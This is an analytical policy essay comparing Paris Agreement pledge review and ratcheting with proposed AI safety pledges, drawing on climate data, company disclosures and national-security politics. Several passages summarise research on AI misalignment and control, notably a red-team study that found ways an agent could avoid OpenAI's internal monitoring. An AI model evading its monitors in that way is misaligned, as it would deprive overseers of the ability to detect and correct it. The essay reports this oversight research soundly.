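Many countries relied heavily on international consultants to compile emissions inventories and projections. Their own expertise was often limited to a few trained officials and was lost when those officials left. A government can submit an excellent report this way without learning much. This is more likely with AI, since a ministry could easily end up asking a developer to explain the risks of its own systems.

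Late submissions make pledges harder to compare. Sabel and Victor complained that countries had submitted nearly all the original pledges too late for others to learn from them. Nine years later, only 16 of 198 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, according to research summarized in *The pulling power of Paris*, from the Norwegian institute NUPI. The reasons included gaps in data and modeling skills, as well as elections and other political trouble. NUPI also notes that there is little systematic research on whether such voluntary systems change what states do.

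Where other reviews have had results, pressure seems to explain them better than learning does. Tørstad and Wiborg cite a study of the International Labour Organization that found reporting improved compliance among democracies and attributed this to political and legal pressure at home. An index that scores technology companies on users' rights has also had some success, and campaigners found its scores newsworthy and easy to use.

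### Where the knowledge is

Companies build all the leading AI models. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the strongest with openly available weights come from Chinese companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023.

The same is true of computing power. The largest operating AI data center in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that Britain opened for its researchers in 2025, runs on about 5 megawatts.

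Companies also hire most of the experts. About 71 percent of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 went into industry and 20 percent into universities, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-staffed government institutes, had only a little over 100 technical staff in 2025.

Governments budget far less for their AI safety institutes than the leading AI companies take in. Britain gave the task force that became its institute an initial 100 million pounds in 2023. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of 100 billion US dollars by July 2026. At that rate, the two companies need a little over three hours to take in the 50 million Canadian dollars that Canada budgeted for its institute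 over five years.

A small institute can still learn a great deal, since testing a model costs far less than building one. But it needs the model, and preferably also the records of how the company trained it and what went wrong, all of which belong to the company.

### What outsiders can see

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how much an outsider can learn from public documents alone. Sixteen companies had made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The team turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

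The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and those that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' practices already matched the promises, which is the baseline problem again.

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score there was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero, but some of them may have excellent security that they prefer not to describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their published agreements with the American AI safety institute. All 16 companies, however, reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise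 those models.

Some high scores also meant little. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks because they made no models that produce either. A government using these scores to find best practices to copy would learn a lot about describing products but very little about preventing their theft.

In July 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals nobody intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used private access to assess this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from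 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and might have recommended the same system to its own companies.

Even with access, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Engineers on the ozone committees could run a new refrigerator for a year and measure the result, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model is misaligned. A reviewer with every document could therefore still be wrong.

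In the autumn of 2026, two companies let assessors work inside them. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like its own employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

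Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to bank examiners who work full time inside a bank, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't refuse them. The embedded assessors report to the company and the public. Unless governments negotiate their own access, they learn only what the assessors are allowed to publish. Redactions are reasonable where details would help an attacker, but they could easily remove the technical detail another country would need to copy a good safeguard. If publication is delayed by a few months, the company might also have replaced the model by then.

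OpenAI and Anthropic also scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, which included no Chinese companies. Outsiders are learning most about the companies that were already the most open, and what works with them may not work with a company that wants to hide something.

### Bodies that could spread the lessons

Four international efforts could carry knowledge about AI safety from one country to another. None of them reviews whether a government kept a pledge or whether its policy worked.

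The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest example of governments learning from each other. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In the members' first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later joint exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information, and again focused on testing methods.

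This matters because reports can't be compared if two institutes can test the same model and get different answers. The first exercise avoided the problem of access, since anyone can download Llama. Testing closed models would require each developer's cooperation, and sharing the results between countries raises questions of secrecy. So the network can teach governments how to test models, but companies still largely decide which ones governments can test and how closely.

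The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments backed at Bletchley, is an expert review of research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards exist. It makes no policy recommendations. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to accept, but it also means a minister can't use it to find out whether Britain's approach works better than Canada's. The report also has to rely on what companies and independent researchers choose to publish.

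The United Nations General Assembly established a newer, 40-member scientific panel in August 2025. The panel is supposed to produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy without prescribing any, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could bring the evidence to many countries that have no AI institute. But it has no power to inspect companies or national testing programs, so it will mostly spread knowledge that others produce.

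The Hiroshima reporting framework looks most like the Paris transparency system, except that companies do the reporting. The OECD launched it in February 2025 so that developers could show how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct. Developers answer a common set of questions on topics such as risk assessment and security, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but a careful developer may still look worse than a less careful one that writes better answers.

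### Has a review changed anyone's policy?

There appears to be no documented case of a government changing its AI safety policy because other governments reviewed its pledge, but governments have made almost no pledges that anyone could review. The case for learning therefore relies on evidence from other fields and from reviews of companies.

In the clearest example from AI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which a model learns from rewards. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI said that it now monitors all such runs for its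 most capable models.

The change fits the gap that the researchers found and came soon afterward, but OpenAI may have been planning it anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the review caused it. Even if it did, only one company learned something about its own system, and it learned it from a nonprofit. Governments could now ask other developers whether they monitor these runs, but nobody has the job of asking on behalf of all governments.

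Governments borrow rules from one another, as the EU did with the American compute threshold and New York did with California's law. But in both cases, lawmakers borrowed before anyone could know how well the original worked. The news that prompted the diplomacy of autumn 2026 came from the AI companies.

Governments have some knowledge of their own about how their programs work. A ministry knows how many evaluators it managed to hire, how long a company took to grant access and what it did with incident reports. California and New York will soon have records of incidents reported under different deadlines, often by the same companies. A reviewer could check whether the shorter deadline brought earlier warnings or just more incomplete reports. Governments would hold much of the evidence for this comparison, although incidents may be too rare for a clear answer.

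## Ratcheting: raising pledges over time when AI moves fast

A government might learn from incident reports in California and New York which reporting deadline works better, but it would still need a reason to pledge more next time. Defenders of the Paris Agreement suggest several. A government may raise its pledge because countries it pays attention to have raised theirs. Early action may have made the policy cheaper and created businesses and voters who want more of it, as Hale argued. Or officials may feel that a new pledge must go beyond the old one, because Article 4.3 calls for progression and going backward would be embarrassing.

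Each of these could work or fail without the others. Falling costs could keep raising pledges even if governments ignored one another, and a government that follows its peers may also lower its pledges when they lower theirs. Climate policy has had three rounds of pledges, which is enough to see whether they rose and get some idea of why.

### The Glasgow round

Governments made their first climate pledges around 2015, and about 160 countries submitted new ones before the Glasgow summit in November 2021. For 112 countries, outsiders can compare the emissions levels that the old and new pledges imply. Of these, 73 strengthened their pledges, 9 kept them the same and 30 weakened them.

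The median country that strengthened its pledge improved it by 14 percentage points, measured against its 2010 emissions, while the median country that weakened its pledge did so by 40 points. More than a quarter of these countries weakened their pledges, even in a round that most observers counted as a success. In total, though, the pledges improved. If governments carried out the Glasgow pledges in full, warming would, by one estimate, reach about 1.9°C by 2100, compared with 2.1 to 3.2°C under the first pledges.

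A regression can test whether governments were responding to one another:

new target = a + b × own old target + θ × average of other countries' old targets

The average gives more weight to countries with closer ties, such as larger trading partners. If governments exploit their partners' restraint, θ should be negative, because a country can win business by not regulating its factories when its trading partners regulate theirs. If climate policy depends only on domestic politics, θ should be about zero. A positive θ would mean that governments pledge more when their partners have done so.

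With trade weights, the estimate for θ is 1.01 (interval 0.40 to 1.63). If a country does 40 percent of its trade with one partner, and that partner's first target had been 10 points stronger, the weighted average would be 4 points higher and the regression would predict that the country's new target would be about 4 points stronger. The estimate was also positive when the weights counted only trade in goods such as steel and cement, where governments should worry most about foreign competitors undercutting them.

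Countries that trade a lot with each other also tend to belong to the same international organizations (correlation 0.69). When the regression included both kinds of tie, the effect of shared membership stayed positive and statistically significant in all but one version, while the effect of trade was never significant. One explanation is that officials who deal with each other on many subjects learn whose promises to believe, and a government that breaks its word on climate may face consequences in other negotiations.

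This is fairly good evidence that pledges move together, but weaker evidence that one pledge causes another. The regression uses pledges from 2015 to explain pledges from 2021, so the influence cannot have run the other way. But countries in the same organizations have much else in common, and they could have raised their pledges because they all had access to the same cheap solar panels. In versions of the regression that allowed for differences between regions, neither trade nor shared membership was statistically significant at the usual level. The result for shared membership also depended partly on how the analysis measured membership.

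Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, studied the same two rounds in about 140 countries and found no effect from belonging to the same organizations. The two analyses measure different things. Van Coppenolle scored each pledge by how much the world would warm if every country were equally ambitious, using whichever standard of fairness suited the country best. The study counted as a country's organizational peers only the quarter of countries that shared the most memberships with it. Pledges converged among countries in the same region, among countries with similar levels of democracy and, less clearly, among countries that vote alike at the United Nations. They diverged among countries with similar incomes. Only the regional result held up consistently in further tests.

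Accounting for region also weakened the results of the other regression, so the safest interpretation is probably that neighboring countries act similarly, for reasons neither analysis can identify.

For *The politics of pledges*, Park (2024) interviewed 76 officials, politicians, campaigners and others about the climate targets that Canada and Australia set in 2021. Canada's government wanted to lead on climate and would have raised its 2030 target anyway, but pressure from other governments pushed it to pledge as much as it thought possible. Australia's government largely resisted pressure over its 2030 target. It did reconsider its position on net zero emissions by 2050 and pledged to reach it, which was politically difficult because a party in the governing coalition opposed the pledge. In both countries, economic and strategic ties with the governments applying the pressure affected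 how well it worked. Peer pressure therefore seems able to raise a pledge, though the more reluctant government, Australia's, responded with a promise for 2050.

### The third round

By September 2025, seven months after the deadline, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their pledges for 2035, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Many more parties submitted theirs later. The IEA (2026), an intergovernmental energy agency, estimated how each round of pledges would affect carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

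| Round of pledges | Implied change in emissions per year |
| --- | --- |
| First round, for 2030 | +0.6% |
| Glasgow round, for 2030 | about −1% |
| Third round, mostly for 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if conditional pledges take effect |

By this measure, most of the gains from ratcheting were lost, partly because the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement for the second time, effective January 2026, and the agency left the abandoned American pledges out of its total. A norm against weaker pledges can do little when a country stops pledging.

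*The new NDCs for 2035* (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, reached a slightly more favorable result. It found that the new pledges would bring emissions in 2035 about 2.5 billion tonnes below the level that the earlier pledges implied for 2030. But emissions have to fall much faster than that to limit warming, so the gap between the pledges and a path that would probably keep warming below 2°C is about 5 billion tonnes wider in 2035 than in 2030.

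Even this depends on a generous assumption. The new pledges of China, India and Russia are weaker than what their existing policies will probably achieve, and for such countries Hooijschuur and colleagues used the policies instead of the pledges. Without that substitution, projected global emissions would be more than 6 billion tonnes higher, and the world's pledges would allow more emissions than its current policies are projected to produce. Projections of current policies are uncertain, but the three countries' pledges look like shallow commitments.

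Other assessments also found little progress. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports the UN Environment Programme's finding that the plans would deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published after the round closed, projected 2.6°C of warming if countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier.

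### Bigger numbers, weaker limits

India's new pledge is stronger on paper than its old one, but total emissions could still rise under it. India had promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 45 percent from 2005 levels by 2030, and it now promises 47 percent by 2035. If it only just meets both targets, its emissions per unit of output will fall by less than 4 percent between 2030 and 2035. With economic growth of 6 percent a year, output would rise by 34 percent over that period, so total emissions could rise by about 29 percent.

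According to *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, India's new pledge requires emissions per unit of output to fall only half as fast as its previous pledge required. The Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland estimates that India could meet the new target with carbon dioxide emissions from 24 percent above 2024 levels, if its economy grows more slowly, to 71 percent above, if it grows faster.

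China and the European Union have used the same freedom in other ways. China promises to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak, as Down To Earth's *Measured targets* explains. This goes further than its earlier promise only to reach a peak, but a higher peak makes the target easier to meet. A 10 percent cut leaves 90 units if emissions peak at 100, and 94.5 if they peak at 105. The European Union decides what its accounts include. *Self-defined progression* concludes that assessors currently cannot tell such choices from real progress, because Article 4.3 lets each party choose how to measure its own progress.

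India also provides the best evidence on whether falling costs lead countries to raise their pledges. By July 2025, half of its power capacity used sources other than fossil fuels, more than four years ahead of its target. According to Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026), existing policies should bring that share to about 70 percent by 2035, but India has pledged only 60 percent. Those policies should also cut emissions per unit of output by 54 to 60 percent, well above the 47 percent it pledged.

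So clean energy spread quickly and the pledge lagged behind. This may be the kind of caution Tørstad and Wiborg describe, in a government that would rather beat its target than miss it. But it means a country can strengthen its policies without raising its pledges. In that case the pledges add very little, and anyone who judges progress by pledges alone will miss this progress.

### Which governments would follow each other on AI

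The nine governments in the Paris Declaration all made the same promises, so AI safety has no first round of individual pledges for governments to respond to. If Canada pledged to test a certain number of models a year and publish the results, Britain and Japan would have a specific commitment to match.

These governments are the kind of group in which climate pledges rose together. They are mostly democracies, they meet in many of the same organizations, and several are neighbors. It is quite plausible that they would raise their AI pledges together, but most of them have no leading developer to regulate. China and the United States are in different regions, have very different political systems, and often vote on opposite sides at the United Nations. The climate data provide no evidence that either would raise a pledge because the other had.

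The climate result on trade is more encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI. Governments did not seem to take advantage of their partners' promises, even in steel and cement, but they often shield those industries from climate policy. Canada gives rebates to companies that face foreign competition, and the European Union has given them free emissions permits. Even with these industries shielded, a strong climate pledge can cover power stations and cars. In AI, the companies most exposed to foreign competition are the frontier developers, so exempting them would remove almost everything important from a safety pledge.

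### Does safety work get cheaper?

Solar power is the standard example of early action that makes later action easier. Max Roser found in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) that the price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent each time the world's total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth. Countries that subsidized expensive panels early therefore made them cheap for everybody else, and created companies and workers who wanted more of them.

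Some AI safety work should get cheaper in a similar way. Once an institute has written a good test, running it on another model costs little, and other countries can use it too. Designing a shared incident report form for twenty countries costs about the same as designing one for two. AI models can also do a growing share of the testing and monitoring, although someone then has to check whether those models are reliable.

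But tests, unlike solar panels, become less useful as AI models improve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, not danger, but a safety test could become uninformative just as fast. Its designers would then have to create a new one, and stronger models may be harder to test.

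The larger difference is that a cheap solar panel replaces coal by producing the same electricity for less money, while even a cheap safety test gives the developer nothing to sell. For a developer in a race, the delay may also matter more than the expense. If waiting three months loses the market to a rival, cutting the price of the test from 10 million dollars to 1 million would hardly help, but cutting the wait to three days might.

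Hale's argument works best for safety measures that also benefit the company or country that takes them. Protecting model weights from theft is the clearest case, since it also protects the company's investment. Companies also profit from making models reliable, because customers do not want an agent that deletes their files. The argument is weaker for telling competitors about a dangerous failure or holding back a profitable model, since these mostly help other people.

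Early pledges could still create supporters. The auditing firms that companies hire under the White House Accord, for example, would gain from stricter rules and from similar rules in other countries. They have skilled staff and steady income, which most safety groups lack. However, they would be awkward supporters because developers pay their fees. A firm can also gain from rules that require more audits without gaining from audits that find more problems.

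### What happens to a pledge in five years

The computing power that the world adds for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued for five years, one Paris cycle, the quarterly additions would grow by 2.5⁵, or about 98-fold. Growth may slow further, as the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023. But Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the largest single AI data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would be about 380 times as large after five years.

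By comparison, energy-related emissions have grown by about 1.1 percent a year since 2010, or less than 6 percent in five years, so conditions are still roughly the same five years after a country makes a climate pledge.

Suppose a government pledges a fixed amount of computing power for safety tests, equal to 1 percent of what the world currently adds for AI in a quarter. Five years later, it doubles the pledge. That is a clear progression in absolute terms, but suppose the world is by then adding about 100 times as much computing power for AI each quarter. The new pledge would equal only about 0.02 percent of that addition, a fiftieth of the original share. India's target, by contrast, became stronger relative to its economy while letting emissions rise.

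A fixed compute threshold has a related problem, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The table applies this rate to a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the figure in the three American state laws.

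| Time since the pledge | Growth in quarterly additions of AI computing power | Operations needed for the same capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.6-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 2.5-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 years | 98-fold | 5.5 × 10^23 |

Within months, developers could match a model just large enough to be covered by the American laws today with one below the threshold. After a little more than two years, an equally capable model would also fall below the European threshold of 10^25. After five years, it would need less than a hundredth of the original computing power. A government that had pledged to test every model above 10^26 could keep that pledge perfectly and still miss a growing number of models as dangerous as the ones it meant to catch.

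The rate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 5 to 14 months, which over five years is a reduction of between 20-fold and 4,000-fold. Their estimate is for general performance in predicting text, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall faster or more slowly.

A norm against weakening pledges would not help here, because the government never weakened the pledge. The norm could even hinder useful changes. As computing power grows, many more models will pass any fixed threshold, and a regulator with a small staff might reasonably want to raise the threshold for some duties and lower it for others. Critics could call raising any threshold backsliding, even if the change as a whole protected people better.

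If governments pledged every year rather than every five years, AI computing would grow about 2.5-fold between pledges instead of 98-fold. But governments were months late with climate pledges that they had five years to prepare, and annual pledges would leave less time for the reviews between them. A government could also renew its pledge whenever models reached a certain capability, instead of on a fixed schedule.

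### More frequent rounds in the laboratory

*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested more frequent commitments and a ban on backsliding separately. The 368 participants played in groups of four that stayed together for five rounds. In each round, everyone received 100 units and could contribute some of them to the group. Each unit contributed gave every member half a unit, so the group received two units in total, but the contributor got back only half a unit.

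Members of some groups made one decision per round, while members of others made five and could add a little more each time. Half the groups of each kind also had a ratchet rule, under which nobody could contribute less than in the previous round.

| Version | Average contribution | First round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One decision per round | 31.5 | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| One decision, ratchet rule | 28.7 | 20.9 | 35.6 |
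| Five decisions per round | 59.5 | 67.8 | 52.1 |
| Five decisions, ratchet rule | 58.4 | 47.1 | 68.1 |

More frequent decisions nearly doubled contributions. The ratchet rule did not significantly change the average contribution, because participants started with smaller contributions when they could not reduce them later. Those contributions then rose, but not enough to make up for the cautious start.

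Small steps help because people pull back sharply when others give less than they do. In the simplest version, participants who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by about 17 units, while those who had given less raised theirs by only about 6. One large, unmatched contribution can therefore do lasting damage to cooperation. With five small decisions, participants can see whether others will follow before getting far ahead of them, so trust has time to build.

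The ratchet rule might do better in a longer game. By the last round, groups with the rule were contributing more than groups without it. If the one-decision groups had kept up that difference for just one more round, total contributions would have been higher with the rule. Five rounds is short for climate policy, which has decades, but it may be more realistic for AI, where governments that start too low may not get many chances to catch up.

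Governments also differ from the participants, who knew exactly what the others had given and could not break the ratchet rule. A government can break the Paris norm, so it has less reason to start cautiously, but the norm also does less to hold it to its pledge later. The finding about frequency seems more likely to apply to governments, because it depends on limiting how much each side can lose at once. For instance, two governments could exchange the results of one model test every month, and either could stop after the first month if it got nothing useful in return.

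### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has already reversed a prominent AI safety pledge. Since 2023, its safety policy had committed it to pause if a model's capabilities got ahead of the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace and the careful one would fall too far behind to do useful research on the most capable models.

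Anthropic still says it wants restraint, provided the restraint applies to everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would let the government block risky training at any frontier company. Each company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Critics think Anthropic is helping to create the race it uses as an excuse. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed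 within a week.

Both sides may be partly right. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, then Anthropic is right that a company that pauses alone loses its lead without stopping the others. But a promise to pause was always going to put the company at a disadvantage in a close race, which is when people relying on the promise would need it most. If Anthropic meant it to hold only while rivals did the same, it could have written that into the promise in 2023.

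OpenAI wrote something like this into its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is more honest about competition, but it lets one careless developer lower the standard for others.

A company's reversal is imperfect evidence of how governments would behave. A government can impose a pause on all its domestic developers at once, which removes much of the pressure that Anthropic described. It would still face foreign competitors, and a new government could drop the pledge, as the United States twice did with the Paris Agreement. Anthropic had also built much of its reputation on safety and employed many people who cared about the promise, so it had more reason than most to keep it.

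Anthropic's original commitment may still have influenced other companies. Under the later Seoul commitments, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks of broadly the same kind. If Anthropic's example contributed to that, it helped spread a weaker version of the policy to companies that had none, even though Anthropic later gave up the strictest part.

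## National security framing and self-set pledges

A government worries most about foreign developers when it sees AI mainly as a source of power over rivals. In other areas of military rivalry, governments have made self-set pledges about battlefield nuclear weapons, bomb-grade uranium and missiles that destroy satellites, and they kept many of them. This is some evidence against the pessimists' view that such pledges are hopeless because no state will hold back because of a promise that nobody enforces. How strong the evidence is depends on what the governments would have done without the pledges.

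### From safety to security

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, crime and weapons. Four months later, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn, it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones.

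In its dispute with the American military, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

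This reasoning is awkward for safety pledges. About six weeks after the ruling, Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, which commits developers to building ways to shut down models under their control. A military customer could easily see that ability as a threat.

Export controls show the same concern with rivals. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centers abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reproduces testimony from an April 2026 congressional hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

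The United States and China also diverged in diplomacy. In July, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that no major Western democracy is a member. By August, Brookings had published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

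At the Shanghai meeting, Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to the Chinese state media report *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). But China's government seems to judge AI by its rival's position too. In an analysis cited by the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists or criminals using dangerous models.

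### What the framing weakens

Secrecy harms learning most directly. If a British test reveals how to make a model help with a pathogen, Britain has good reason to classify the result, but then a Canadian official can't learn from it unless Britain shares it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage both an organization's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. In another, Ding finds that sharing complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

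Secrecy also weakens mobilization. Campaigners may not know how many models a classified program tested, let alone what it found. In Melnick and Smith's model, even strong pressure achieves little when monitoring is that poor.

Rivalry changes the payoffs on which focal points depend. The political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed a simple way to describe this in 1988. If a state gains V and its rival gains W, the state values the outcome at

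U = V − k(W − V),

where k measures how much it minds its rival gaining more. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain.

In the earlier game, two states decided whether to make their companies wait three months for safety tests. Releasing at once was better for A by 1, whatever B did. If A also gives weight k to its position relative to B, the advantage grows to 1 + 4k, because a state that releases alone ends up 4 ahead and a state that waits alone ends up 4 behind. The table also shows how A would value sharing a safety test that helps A by 1 and B by 3.

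| k | A's advantage from releasing at once | A's value from sharing the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 |

At k = 1, domestic supporters would have to impose a penalty five times as large as before for breaking a pledge to wait, and A would refuse to share a test that makes it safer. But the game about incident deadlines doesn't change, because the two states get equal payoffs in every cell and W − V is therefore always zero. Even bitter rivals could use a common deadline if it helped both equally.

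Nobody has measured k. It is presumably close to zero between Britain and Canada, which already share intelligence, but the chip rule suggests it is large between the United States and China. National security framing may therefore do little harm to pledges among allies.

Foreign criticism is harder to use when the critic is a competitor. The foreign critics in Tingley and Tomz's experiments weren't competing with the United States for military advantage. A Chinese official can dismiss the American report on DeepSeek as an attempt to help American companies, and the accusation is plausible because the American center has a duty to protect those companies from foreign rules. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology".

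Finally, security agencies take over decisions that legislatures might have made. A spy agency can sign a testing agreement with a developer without the legislative debate that, in Simmons's account, gives treaties some of their influence. Campaigners who hear about the agreement later have no vote to sway. Officials can still hold one another to a pledge, as they might in China, but the public loses much of its role. Ratcheting also weakens, because a government is less likely to follow other countries' stronger pledges when it can't see whether those countries are keeping them.

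### Would voters accept losing the lead?

Politicians who oppose AI safety rules often warn that China will win the race. This warning would badly weaken mobilization if it persuaded voters, but a majority in an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if this potentially gave China the lead, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, even with the warning about China. Swartz works for the polling firm, names no outside sponsor, and paraphrases the question without giving percentages for the answers.

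In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Voters were choosing between two ways of protecting national security, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would view a safety rule that would actually help China.

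Gallup asked a related question in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that wants the United States to win the technology competition with China. Eighty percent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The result is more convincing because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want it, but the question didn't mention China.

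In a March 2025 Change Research survey, a majority of voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, but a majority also preferred stricter rules at home. A politician can therefore appeal to public opinion whether breaking a safety pledge or keeping it. None of these polls asked about a pledge that China had matched. Such a pledge ought to be easier to defend because it doesn't require giving up the lead.

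### The nuclear pledges of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush had not negotiated these promises with Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched them eight days later, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated them for Russia and went somewhat further.

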